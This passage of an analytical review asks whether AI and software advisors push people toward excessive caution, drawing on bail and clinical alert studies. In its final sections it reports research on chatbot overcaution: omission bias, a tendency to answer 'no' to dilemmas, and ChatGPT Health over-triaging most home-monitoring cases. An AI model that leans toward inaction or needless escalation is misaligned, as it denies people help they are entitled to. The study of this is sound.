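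The radiologist overruled the AI in both versions, so jurors cannot have been punishing radiologists who seemed to "rubber-stamp" its finding, as Carey suggests. Jurors may have seen the first reading as proof that the radiologist had formed an independent opinion, or they may have thought that two looks at a scan are more careful than one. The experiment changed the number of readings and their order at the same time, so the results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

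Both experiments used short written cases, and Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* notes that most real malpractice claims never reach a jury. Claims are also rare relative to the number of scans. Ben Strong, chief medical officer of a radiology company, told Carey that an average radiologist faces at least one claim for every 100,000 imaging studies, or about one every seven years.

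A small legal risk can still affect a radiologist's decisions, because an extra scan costs the radiologist almost nothing. Grayson Baird, who worked on both experiments, argues that the penalty for wrongly disagreeing with AI discourages radiologists from disagreeing at all. Patients then go through the anxiety and discomfort of follow-up tests, and everyone pays more for health care.

All of these cases involved missed disease, so no participant judged a radiologist who deferred to a false alarm. In the stroke case, a false alarm could lead doctors to withhold t-PA from a patient who needed it, which might leave the patient permanently disabled. The experiments did not test whether jurors would excuse that mistake because the doctor had followed the software. If jurors would readily excuse it, doctors have a strong incentive to defer to warnings, but the incentives are more balanced if jurors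 would blame the doctor just as much.

Doctors seem unsure what the law will expect of them. Mansi and Riedl showed ten doctors a mock-up of an AI system that recommends drug doses and asked what could go wrong. The doctors worried that they or their colleagues might default to the AI's decision in a busy hospital, and they did not know how they would need to change their usual ways of reducing legal risk. Mansi and Riedl point out that doctors may hesitate to use their own judgment if they expect blame for disregarding the AI, or may ignore the AI altogether if they expect blame whatever they do. Ten interviews are too few to show how common these concerns are.

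Natale (2025), in *Defensive medicine in the era of artificial intelligence*, expects defensive medicine to take new forms as hospitals adopt AI. Doctors might order unnecessary tests, write long notes to justify following or departing from the software's advice, or refuse to use it. But Natale argues that courts could treat an unjustified refusal to use adequate AI as negligent.

### How much blame it takes to change a decision

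In McLaughlin and Spiess's theory, a person who acts against a cautious recommendation suffers an extra loss *D* if harm follows. The theory also lets us calculate how large *D* must be to change a decision.

Suppose that a drug does 1 unit of good if it causes no harm and 9 units of damage if it does, and that the software recommends against it. A doctor who cares about the patient but also fears blame will prescribe the drug only if

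(1 − *p*) × 1 > *p* × (9 + *D*).

The table shows how much blame it takes to stop the doctor from prescribing to patients who should have the drug:

| Risk of harm | Expected value of the drug to the patient | Extra loss at which the doctor stops prescribing |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | +0.70 | 23.3 |
| 5% | +0.50 | 10.0 |
| 7% | +0.30 | 4.3 |
| 9% | +0.10 | 1.1 |

Mild fear changes only close decisions, in which the patient has little to lose. A doctor would deny the drug to a patient with a 3% risk only if they feared an extra loss more than twice as bad as the harm to the patient. That is possible, since a doctor may care more about their own career than about a stranger's health, but it requires a lot of fear or very little concern for the patient.

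Fear of blame also keeps doctors from using information that the software lacks. Suppose the software recommends against the drug for 100 patients. The doctor examines them and learns that 60 have a 5% risk of harm and the other 40 have a 20% risk. A doctor without fear would treat the 60 and produce 30 units of good. A doctor with an extra loss of 12 would treat nobody. If the doctor would have judged these patients' risks just as well without the software, its recommendation deprives them of 30 units of good with no benefit. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that, in some settings, any recommendation the software could give is worse than none.

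That outcome is less likely when the software has useful information of its own. In one of the paper's examples, the human and the software each see a separate random number between 0 and 1, and acting causes harm if the two numbers add up to at least 1. The software recommends caution whenever its number is above one half. If each missed benefit counts as a loss of 1 and each harm as a loss of 9, a human alone loses an average of 0.45 per case. A human who hears the recommendation and has no fear of blame loses 0.225. A human who is so afraid of blame that they never override a recommendation to be cautious loses about 0.238.

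Fear makes that person too cautious, but it cancels only about 6% of the value of the software's information. So even if recorded warnings make people overcautious, an advisor can still do more good than harm, depending on how much information it provides that its user doesn't already have.

### When a recommendation gives cover

The same theory predicts that a recommendation to take a risk will make people bolder. A change in Kentucky law made it possible to test this. In 2011, the state's courts were using a checklist that scored each arrested person from 0 to 24 for the risk of missing court or committing a new crime. An official told the judge over the phone whether the risk was low, moderate or high, and the judge set bail within a few minutes. In June of that year, a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone rated low or moderate risk. A judge could override the recommendation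 by giving a brief reason, such as "flight risk".

In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) studied about 131,000 cases from before and after the change. The law called for much more leniency than judges had been showing. About 90% of cases fell into the low and moderate groups, but judges had been releasing defendants without money bail in only 32% of cases.

The formula for the scores stayed the same during this period, and judges could already hear the risk levels. If recommendations matter only because they convey information about risk, the new ones should have changed nothing. Albright proposes instead that a recommendation reduces the blame for a mistake. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that judges have more reason to fear blame for leniency than for harshness, because only mistakes of leniency come to light. After the law changed, a judge could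 point out that the legislature had recommended release.

Suppose money bail keeps half of defendants in jail, and a judge expects ten times as much criticism when someone released without it commits a crime as when someone is kept in jail. In Albright's model, that judge will demand money bail whenever the probability of misconduct is above 0.5/10, or 5%. If the recommendation halves the criticism for a crime, the threshold rises to 10%, even though the judge's estimate of the risk has not changed.

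Albright estimates that the recommendation raised release without money bail by about 15 percentage points, from 31% of low- and moderate-risk cases. The estimate accounts for other changes over time by comparing these cases with high-risk ones, for which the law made no recommendation. The increase appeared at every risk score from 0 to 13.

Albright also compared defendants just on either side of the cut-off, whose risks were nearly the same. Those who scored 13 received a recommendation for release, and those who scored 14 did not. After the law, defendants who scored 13 were 12.7 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail. The gap was already 6.5 points before the law, partly because judges heard the word "moderate" for a score of 13 and "high" for a score of 14. Albright estimates that the recommendation itself accounts for the remaining 6.2 points. This is an increase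 of about 40%, since judges released only 16% of defendants who scored 14 without money bail.

The law also required judges to consider risk levels, which had been optional before, so some of the 6.2 points could reflect judges who had previously ignored the levels. Albright estimated that judges had used them in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the cases in which they had not, she put the effect of the recommendation at 30% to 40% in these marginal cases. She also looked at people who faced only minor charges and had none of the risk factors on the checklist. Judges could learn little from a "low risk" label that was not already obvious about these people, yet release without money bail rose by about 15 points for them too.

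Albright's results are strong evidence that a recommendation can change decisions without changing beliefs about risk. They are weaker evidence that fear of blame was the reason, because court records do not show what judges feared. Judges may have followed the recommendation because they respected the legislature's wishes, or because agreeing was slightly easier than giving a reason for disagreeing. Albright does cite some anecdotes that support her explanation. For example, during attempts at bail reform in New York City, judges routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to.

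The effect in Kentucky does not seem to have lasted. Megan Stevenson's earlier study of the same law found that release without money bail rose by 13 points in the first months. More than half of that gain had disappeared by the start of 2016, according to The Intercept (2020), and Stevenson said that judges were returning to their old habits. If the recommendation protected judges from blame in 2011, it is not clear why it would have protected them less later. But Kentucky stopped using the original checklist in 2013, so the decline may have had other causes.

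A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) concludes that reforms of this kind in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration, and that judges differed greatly in how closely they followed the recommendations. Bail could become more lenient without reducing incarceration much, because some people who received money bail would have paid it and gone home anyway.

The extra leniency may or may not have been an improvement. Judges who hear complaints only about the people they release are probably too cautious to begin with, so a recommendation that offsets this pressure could bring them closer to the right threshold. But a legislature could also recommend too much leniency, and judges would be protected from blame for following that recommendation too.

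Withdrawing a recommendation to release people can have the opposite effect. Albright describes a study by Hausman of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which detains people it may deport. The release rate halved after the agency removed release recommendations from its software. The agency changed the software's risk predictions at the same time, so the fall cannot be attributed to the removal alone.

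### Judges before an election

If fear of blame makes people follow warnings, they should follow them more closely when the public is watching. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) tested this with elected bail judges in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*. Just before an election, these judges became much more likely to follow the software's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. Soon afterwards, their decisions returned to normal. This timing suggests that scrutiny was the cause, since a change in the judges' beliefs about risk would not obviously disappear so quickly.

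Opponents can easily attack a judge who releases someone against a recommendation to detain. Albright mentions a district attorney in Milwaukee who faced calls for removal after someone on low bail committed a lethal crime. Critics complained, among other things, that the bail was inconsistent with the defendant's risk assessment. She also cites a finding that judges become harsher after police arrest an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime, which suggests that public attention can make judges more cautious even without a recommendation on file.

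That last finding also suggests another reading of the election study. Judges who want to look tough before an election may detain more people with or without software, and use any software recommendations to choose whom to detain. The software would then affect which defendants go to jail without making judges more cautious overall.

The study covered 38,953 bail hearings, but only 17 of its 55 judges were up for re-election, so a few unusual judges could have influenced the result. Judges also released 67% of the defendants whom the software recommended detaining, according to the appendix by Angelova and colleagues, and the figure was almost the same for judges who faced re-election at some point in the study. Any blame a judge risks by ignoring a recommendation to detain is therefore usually too small to decide the case.

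Rates of missed hearings and new arrests changed little around the elections. Judges may have been too cautious, detaining people who would have caused no trouble, or any reduction in misconduct may have been too small to detect with so few judges. The software recommended detention in only a fifth of cases, so if judges released 10 percentage points fewer of these defendants, the change would affect just 2% of all defendants. Even if 40% of that 2% would otherwise have missed court or been arrested again, the overall rate of misconduct would fall by only 0.8 points.

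## Clinical alerts: warnings ignored and warnings obeyed

The argument's fourth premise is that users heed warnings. Hospitals are a good place to test this because their software issues many warnings and records what the doctor does next.

### How a prescribing alert works

When a doctor selects a drug on an electronic order form, the software compares it with the patient's record, which may include other medicines, allergies and laboratory results. If the order matches one of the software's rules, a message interrupts the doctor. According to *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts*, messages about drugs that interact usually explain the interaction and the harm it could cause, and often recommend monitoring the patient, changing the dose or stopping a drug.

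*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) examines allergy alerts at a large hospital in Alabama. An alert there halts the order until the doctor accepts the warning or overrides it and picks a reason from a list. Alerts appear when the ordered drug is on the patient's allergy list, but also when it belongs to the same class as a listed drug, as morphine does with codeine, or to a wider group that might cause similar reactions. For example, ordering the diuretic furosemide triggers an alert if the patient is allergic to the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Only 9.7% of the hospital's allergy alerts in 2023 concerned the exact drug on the patient's allergy list.

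### How often doctors override alerts

The override rate is the share of alerts that users dismiss without acting on them. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites rates between 49% and 96% for drug interaction alerts in different health systems, with a median of 87%. More recent figures are often near the top of that range. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (Alruwaili, Paul-Chima and Nneoma, 2026) reports that doctors now consistently override more than 90% of interaction alerts. In Alabama, doctors overrode 98.9% of the 101,492 allergy alerts they received in 2023.

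Doctors also ignore alerts that offer help. Pradhan, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of an Electronic Health Record–Based Interruptive Alert Among Patients With Headaches*, randomly assigned 38 primary care clinics in Pennsylvania to use a new alert or not. The alert opened when a doctor entered a headache diagnosis and offered a questionnaire, a menu of recommended drugs and tests, and a link for consulting a neurologist. Of 2,677 alerts, doctors overrode or dismissed 83%, ignored 5% and acted on 11%. After six months, patients at clinics with the alert had improved no more than patients at the others.

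Part of the problem was that the alert often appeared for the wrong patients. In the 1,355 records the researchers checked, 46% of patients either had no confirmed headache disorder of the relevant kind or were already seeing a neurologist. The trial is only indirect evidence about risk advisors, because doctors may feel freer to ignore an offer of help than a warning of danger.

How forcefully an alert interrupts the doctor seems to matter a great deal. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a hospital that sorts its alerts into three levels. The system intercepted 1% of the prescriptions that triggered a reminder, 54% for a warning and 97% for a mandatory alert. The hospital used different levels for different kinds of problem, so force may not explain the whole gap. Still, these rates show that how often users heed warnings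 can range from almost never to almost always within one hospital, depending on the kind of alert.

### Why most alerts are false alarms

Even an accurate alert will usually be wrong if the danger it is meant to detect is rare. Suppose doctors place 1,000 orders for a drug, and 10 of them would harm the patient. The alert fires for 90% of the dangerous orders (its sensitivity) and 10% of the safe ones.

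| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous orders | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Safe orders | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| All orders | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

The alert fires 108 times and is right 9 times, or 8.3%. A doctor who could recognise every false alarm would override the other 99, an override rate of 92%.

Making the alert more sensitive would barely help. Even if it caught all 10 dangerous orders, only 10 of 109 alerts, or 9.2%, would be correct. Halving the false alarm rate to 5% would help more, raising that share to about 15%.

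The doctor in this example may do better by ignoring the alert. If the drug does either 1 unit of good or 9 units of damage, as in earlier examples, it is worth prescribing at any risk below 10%. The alert raises the estimated risk from 1% to 8.3%, which is still below that threshold. If the doctor goes ahead with all 108 flagged orders, the 99 safe ones produce 99 units of good and the 9 dangerous ones cause 81 units of damage, for a net gain of 18, compared with zero if the doctor cancels them all.

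If the harm were more serious, at 20 units per dangerous order, the threshold would be 1/21, or about 4.8%, and going ahead with all 108 orders would cause a net loss of 81 units. A doctor with no other information should then obey the alert, even though it is wrong 11 times out of 12.

Real systems can perform about as poorly as this example. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* cites a test of a widely used model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Only 12% of its alerts were correct, and it missed two thirds of the cases. At one large medical centre described in *Using shared clinical decision support*, doctors received an average of 48 alerts per admission, and a later review classed 92% of them as clinically insignificant.

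### Overload and learned dismissal

Researchers have two main explanations for alert fatigue. According to the overload explanation, doctors have limited attention and give less of it to each alert as the number of alerts grows, even if all of them are useful. According to the learned dismissal explanation, doctors stop reading a type of alert once they learn that it is usually wrong, even if it rarely appears.

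The evidence for overload comes mainly from comparing settings with more and fewer alerts. *Using shared clinical decision support* cites a finding that doctors paid less attention to each alert when they received more per patient visit. Alruwaili and colleagues describe research in British primary care in which override rates rose with the number of alerts. But a system that produces more alerts probably also produces more irrelevant ones, so the same pattern could arise because doctors have learned to dismiss alerts.

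The Alabama study is better evidence of learned dismissal. Doctors there told the researchers informally that they often knew when a false alarm was coming and picked a meaningless reason for overriding it, such as the default option. They overrode 98.5% of alerts when the recorded allergic reaction was potentially life-threatening and 98.9% when it was not, and the rate was also almost the same whether or not the patient had received the drug before. Doctors who were reading the alerts would probably have distinguished more between these cases, although overloaded doctors might have missed the differences too.

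If doctors learn to dismiss alerts that are usually irrelevant, they should also keep responding to alerts that are usually relevant. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts about common painkillers for patients whose genes affect how they break down these drugs. Doctors overrode 40% of the alerts in both 2020 and 2024, and a slightly lower share in the years between, so they did not become more dismissive over the five years.

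If doctors learn to dismiss an alert, any excessive caution it causes should fade as they gain experience with it, so a trial of only a few months could overstate the long-term effect. There is less reason to expect caution to fade if doctors ignore alerts because of overload, since an alert that arrives among dozens of others may get little attention from the start.

### Whether doctors are right to override

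Many overrides are sound. In 70% of the Alabama alerts, the patient had already received the drug, and in 52% they had received it after the hospital recorded the allergy. Masud and colleagues suggest that the hospital could safely suppress between 52% and 70% of its allergy alerts. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* found that the content of a hospital's medication alerts was mostly appropriate, but many of the alerts were irrelevant to the patient's situation.

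However, a doctor who overrides nearly every alert will also override the ones that matter. If doctors dismissed 98.9% of the alerts in the earlier example regardless of content, they would act on only about 0.1 of the 9 correct ones. Masud and colleagues cite research in which inappropriate overrides raised the risk of harm from a drug sixfold. A recorded override may also count against the doctor in court.

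The override rate alone therefore cannot show whether doctors are exercising judgment. A better test is whether they override more often when the danger is lower. With the painkiller alerts, doctors seemed to distinguish between patients. They overrode 60% of alerts for patients with a previous painkiller of this type on record, while the published counts imply that they overrode only 37 of the other 949 alerts, or about 4%. Past use is sensible to consider, but it does not guarantee safety, since a painkiller can cause bleeding after months without trouble.

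Despite the high override rates, alerts do change some prescriptions. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies, of which 58 (84%) reported an improvement in prescribing. These were 8 of the 13 randomised trials and 50 of the 56 other studies, so weaker study designs may have exaggerated the benefit. Most of the studies did not meet the review's quality criteria.

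A better prescribing record does not necessarily mean better care. A study that counts every cancelled order as a success treats stopping a useful prescription the same as stopping a dangerous one. Only 11 of the 69 studies reported what happened to patients. The review counts the trial of a near-hard stop for warfarin as an improvement in prescribing, although an ethics board ended that trial early to protect patients.

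### The warfarin trial

The antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole makes bleeding much more likely in patients who take warfarin. Penn Medicine quotes the lead researcher, Brian Strom, calling this "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter." Pharmacists at the University of Pennsylvania's hospital already telephoned doctors who ordered both drugs, but some doctors kept prescribing them together.

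In *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe their team's test of a stronger warning at two Philadelphia hospitals. The trial began in August 2006 with 1,981 eligible clinicians, nearly all junior doctors. The researchers randomly assigned half of the clinicians to the new alert and left the other half with the pharmacists' calls. They analysed data from 1,971 clinicians.

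The alert appeared when a clinician ordered warfarin or the antibiotic for a patient already taking the other, or ordered both at once. It blocked the order with a message that the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. Clinicians who wanted to order warfarin were told to stop the antibiotic first. To get around the block, they could either call the pharmacy or enter that the antibiotic was for preventing a particular kind of pneumonia. They used the pneumonia option only seven times.

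The researchers counted a response as desirable if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. They analysed 194 alerts in the intervention group and 148 orders in the control group that would have triggered one:

| | New alert | Pharmacist's call |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 55 | 45 |
| Patients | 52 | 44 |
| Alerts, or orders that would have triggered one | 194 | 148 |
| Drug not reordered within ten minutes | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |

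After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinicians, the odds of reordering were 88% lower with the alert. The ten-minute limit may have exaggerated this advantage, because a pharmacist's call could have changed an order later than that. The effect was greatest in the first three months and then declined steadily, but some of it remained at the end of the trial. Clinicians may have learned to dismiss the alert, or they may have learned to order the combination only when they really wanted it. In the second case, more of the remaining orders would be deliberate ones that clinicians were unlikely to abandon.

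Each month, the researchers also looked for patients who had missed a drug they needed because of the alert. They found four:

- One patient received the antibiotic three days late.
- A critically ill patient did not receive the antibiotic to prevent an infection.
- One patient received warfarin a day late.
- Another received warfarin three days late.

The university's review board considered these cases serious enough to end the trial in February 2007, a few weeks early. The board had originally questioned whether it was ethical to deny the control group the alert, because the benefit seemed so obvious.

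The researchers searched the four patients' medical records for infections or clots that the delays could have caused and found none.

### What four delayed treatments can establish

This trial is the clearest clinical case of a warning that caused too much caution. Random assignment makes the alert's effect on prescribing hard to dispute, and the researchers looked specifically for patients who went without a drug they needed. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports that David Bates, a doctor who wrote an editorial about the trial, was especially concerned about the delayed antibiotic, which is the best drug for some serious infections. He judged that delaying treatment was riskier for these patients than taking the two drugs together. If he was right, the benefit of prescribing the antibiotic outweighed the harm described in the alert, so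 withholding it was too cautious by the decision threshold.

The clinicians may not have been overcautious, however. Strom thought that they had probably been distracted mid-order and never called the pharmacist. On that account, the inconvenience of the extra step stopped them. They did not overestimate the risk of bleeding, give it too much weight or fear blame. The patients missed a useful drug either way, but an easier way around the block might have prevented the delays without changing anyone's view of the risk.

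With only four cases, the size of the problem is also very uncertain. Four of 52 patients is 7.7%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 19%. The comparison with the control group is weak too. If four of the 96 patients would have had delays regardless of the alert, all four would have been in the same group by chance about 12% of the time. But the researchers also examined each case and judged that the alert was probably or definitely responsible.

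The trial cannot show whether the alert did more harm than good. Strom and Schinnar point out that someone would have to review the records of patients who received both drugs to find out how many had bled. Preventing even one fatal bleed could have justified several delays that caused no injury, but the delays would be harder to justify if most of the patients would have been safe with closer monitoring. According to Penn Medicine, about 300 patients a year at the two hospitals still received both drugs after the trial, sometimes for good reason, as with some HIV patients.

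### A warning against a safe antibiotic

Larger but non-randomised evidence of excessive caution comes from California. Many hospital systems warn doctors not to give cephalosporins, a common group of antibiotics, to patients with a penicillin allergy. Macy, McCormick and colleagues (2021) argue in *Association Between Removal of a Warning Against Cephalosporin Use* that this warning is outdated because research has not shown a clinically significant cross-reaction between the two kinds of drug. They also cite evidence that patients who receive substitutes have more surgical infections and more infections with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea.

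In December 2017, the health provider Kaiser Permanente removed the warning in Southern California but kept it in Northern California. Macy and colleagues compared the 4.2 million patients who took antibiotics in the two regions during the year before and the year after. The table gives cephalosporins as a share of all courses of antibiotics:

| Patients | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
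| South, penicillin allergy | 17.9% | 27.0% |
| South, no penicillin allergy | 25.8% | 26.4% |
| North, penicillin allergy | 15.3% | 16.2% |
| North, no penicillin allergy | 23.7% | 24.4% |

Once the warning was gone, patients with a penicillin allergy received cephalosporins about as often as other patients did. Cephalosporins' share of the allergic patients' antibiotic courses rose by 9.1 percentage points in the south and by 0.9 points in the north. The 8.2-point difference amounts to about 29,000 antibiotic courses a year. Doctors in the south also prescribed less clindamycin and fewer quinolones, two of the usual substitutes.

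The rate of anaphylaxis, the most dangerous allergic reaction, did not rise significantly. New cephalosporin allergies followed 1.0% of courses before the change and 0.9% afterwards. The old warning had apparently discouraged a useful treatment without preventing any detectable harm. But treatments did not fail less often after its removal, so the evidence that the warning hurt patients comes mainly from the earlier research on substitutes. Doctors may also have taken the removal as a sign that specialists considered the drugs safe, which would explain some of the increase in their use.

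Cluck's *Reducing Alert Fatigue, Improving Patient Care* describes a newer study by Zimmer and colleagues (2026) that found a similar pattern among patients for whom a cephalosporin was a first-choice drug. After a hospital removed its alert, cephalosporin use rose from 27% to 67% in patients with more serious penicillin allergies. It did not rise in patients with the most severe allergies, which suggests that doctors still took real danger into account.

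These results are surprising given that doctors in Alabama overrode 97.8% of allergy alerts for cephalosporins. The likely explanation is that an override rate includes only orders that someone starts to place. A doctor who has seen the warning before may choose another antibiotic from the outset, and the software then records no alert. An alert with a high override rate can therefore still make doctors too cautious if they learn from it to avoid the drug.

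### Alerts that call for more treatment

Alerts can also warn that a patient is getting too little treatment. Smith, Lanham and colleagues (2024), in *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing*, tested alerts at a Michigan health system for patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke. The alert appeared when a prescription for apixaban or rivaroxaban, two newer blood thinners, did not follow the drug's label.

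Of 243 alerts, 172 warned that a dose was too low (140 for apixaban and 32 for rivaroxaban), 62 warned that a dose was too high, and 9 concerned drug interactions. A low dose reduces the risk of bleeding but gives less protection against stroke. If doctors chose low doses because they feared causing a bleed, most of these alerts were correcting excessive caution.

Doctors changed the prescription after 34% of the alerts, a much higher response than in Alabama. The alerts covered only errors on which there was clear agreement, and only 6.6% were false alarms caused by incomplete data. But because all the doctors in the trial received some version of the alert, it is unclear how many would have corrected the dose without one. A few cases also resembled the delays in Philadelphia. After six alerts, the doctor cancelled the order and did not place another within a week. In four of those cases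 no new order ever followed, though the researchers do not report whether those patients went without a drug they needed.

Sepsis alerts push more strongly towards treatment, because antibiotics work best when doctors give them early. The SCREEN trial tested one such alert on hospital wards in Saudi Arabia between 2019 and 2021. The software looked for at least two of three danger signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. According to the trial's protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, the software then sent a "possible sepsis alert" to the patient's nurses and doctors, who had to acknowledge it.

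At first, the alert ran silently on every ward. The researchers then made it visible on a few more wards at a time, in random order, until it was visible on all of them. Critical Care Reviews, which summarises the results for 60,055 patients, reports that 80.8% of patients who triggered a visible alert started new antibiotics during their ward stay, compared with 72.2% of those who triggered a silent one. The share who received intravenous fluids within 12 hours was 14.4% with visible alerts and 6.8% with silent ones.

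Whether the extra treatment was worthwhile depends on which estimate of deaths is correct. In the raw figures, about 3.2% of patients died in hospital with the visible alert and 3.1% without it. But wards with the alert were treating sicker patients, partly because more wards had the alert during the pandemic. After the researchers adjusted for the time period and for differences between wards, the risk of death was 15% lower with the alert (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%).

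More treatment also brought more complications. For every 10,000 patients, the adjusted estimates imply about 49 fewer deaths, 14 more infections with *C. difficile* and 69 more patients starting dialysis or a similar kidney treatment. On those figures, most people would consider the alert worthwhile. But if the alert's true effect on deaths is close to zero, it led doctors to overtreat. The adjusted estimate is more credible than the raw one because it allows for the pandemic. However, it depends on how well the statistical model separates the alert's effect from everything else that changed.

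Other research on sepsis alerts is mixed. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death where hospitals used alerts. In a Thai trial described in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, an alert raised the share of sepsis patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%. But *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* includes a randomised trial in which an alert for septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis, made almost no difference to early treatment (39.0% against 38.9%). The doctors may have ignored the alert, or may already have recognised the patients who needed help.

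## Which way chatbots lean when they advise

A hospital alert has fixed wording, so anyone can check which harms it mentions. A chatbot writes new advice for every question and can describe a danger at any length. Testing the fifth premise, that advisors show the harms of acting more fully than the harms of not acting, therefore requires collecting a chatbot's answers to many questions and checking whether they consistently lean one way.

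Researchers have mostly tested chatbots' advice with moral dilemmas and descriptions of symptoms, and excessive caution would look different in each. An overcautious chatbot would advise people to do nothing in a dilemma, but it would tell someone with a mild sore throat to see a doctor.

### Moral dilemmas

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compares people's choices with the advice of several large language models, the software behind chatbots. In the first study, the models and a representative sample of 285 Americans responded to 22 dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than the participants in dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good. When the best overall outcome conflicted with a moral rule, the models usually endorsed inaction and showed more omission bias than the participants did.

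A model that advises against acting may favor the outcome of inaction rather than inaction itself. To rule this out, researchers can write two versions of a dilemma in which doing nothing leads to opposite outcomes. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026), which borrows this method from Cheung and colleagues, gives the example of a driver who has badly injured a deer. In one version, a friend will put the deer down only if the driver asks. In the other, the friend is about to do it and will stop only if the driver objects.

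| Advice when the friend is waiting | Advice when the friend is about to act | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the friend to do it | Let the friend do it | Consistently favours killing the deer |
| Don't ask | Stop the friend | Consistently favours leaving the deer alive |
| Don't ask | Let the friend do it | Omission bias |
| Ask the friend to do it | Stop the friend | Action bias |

In a second study, with 474 participants, Cheung and colleagues found the same omission bias and a separate tendency to answer "no". Most models would answer "no" both when asked whether to go through with a plan and when asked whether to abandon it, so their advice depended on the wording of the question. The human participants did not do this. Both tendencies also appeared in a third study, which had 491 participants and used everyday dilemmas from Reddit.

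The researchers also compared models before and after fine-tuning, the extra training that turns a model into a helpful chatbot. They concluded that fine-tuning was the likely source of both tendencies. According to 404 Media, the paper warns that the moral intuitions of developers and laypeople can be a bad guide to how a chatbot should behave. People show omission bias themselves, so a chatbot trained to give answers they like could pick it up from them. This does not explain the tendency to answer "no", which people don't share.

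### Retests on newer models

If fine-tuning is the cause, the lean could change with every new model. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) tested ten models from three companies on 20 dilemmas and collected about 1.35 million answers. The newest models included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, both from 2026.

A model might answer "no" because it favors the word, because "no" comes last in the list of options, or because it tends to reject whatever the question proposes. Huang varied these separately, partly by replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. Without extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose a course of action 91 percentage points less often when that required answering "yes" than when it required answering "no". Nearly all of this gap came from the word and its position. At its lowest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6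 Luna had almost no preference for either word, but with neutral labels it chose a course 42 percentage points more often when that meant agreeing with the proposal than when it meant rejecting it. A general tendency to reject proposals therefore no longer describes chatbots well, and may never have.

The models' bias toward the word "no" may also matter less to ordinary users, who usually get advice in prose. When Huang let the models state their decisions in their own words, 97.5% of the answers chose one course of action. These decisions agreed well with the numerical ratings the same models gave each course.

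In October 2026, Lee and colleagues tested 13 models, many of them a year or more old, for omission bias, which Huang did not measure. They used 218 pairs of dilemmas, and the share of pairs that showed the bias ranged from 6% for GPT-4o to 55% for Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google. In each of the three model families tested at two sizes, the larger model showed less bias. For Llama 3.1, the rate was 49% in the small version and 11% in the large one.

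These rates overstate how often the bias would appear in ordinary dilemmas, because the researchers picked cases on which moral theories disagree. The eight models in the main test showed omission bias in 30% of the selected pairs on average, but in only 17% of a random sample from the full set.

The scoring can also mistake a tendency to answer "no" for omission bias, because "no" meant inaction in every pair. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had the strongest tendency to answer "no" in Huang's study, favoured inaction in both versions of 17.9% of the pairs and action in both versions of only 0.5%. Some of that gap may come from this tendency rather than from a preference for inaction.

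Lee and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias by changing the instructions. Asking the eight models to think step by step cut the average rate of omission bias from 30% to 14%, but action bias rose from 6% to 14%. The models then showed the two biases equally often, but still contradicted themselves in 28% of the pairs. When the researchers asked for a tentative answer followed by the best case against it, omission bias rose to 40%.

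There is good evidence that older and smaller models lean towards inaction in moral dilemmas, and weaker evidence that larger, newer ones do. But few people ask a chatbot about dilemmas like whether to kill a deer, and the lean may not carry over to practical questions such as whether to see a doctor.

### The ChatGPT Health test

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested how OpenAI's health service triages patients, or decides how urgently they need care, soon after its first release in January 2026. Clinicians wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with only symptoms and medical history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. The researchers ran each of the 60 descriptions under 16 conditions, which varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether friends or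 family had played down the symptoms, producing 960 responses.

The chatbot had to choose one of four levels of urgency. Three doctors had already decided which levels were acceptable, and for half of the descriptions they accepted only one. The results for that half were:

| Correct advice | Responses | Chatbot agreed | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | Too much care (64.8%) |
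| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | Few errors |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | Some errors |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | Too little care (51.6%) |

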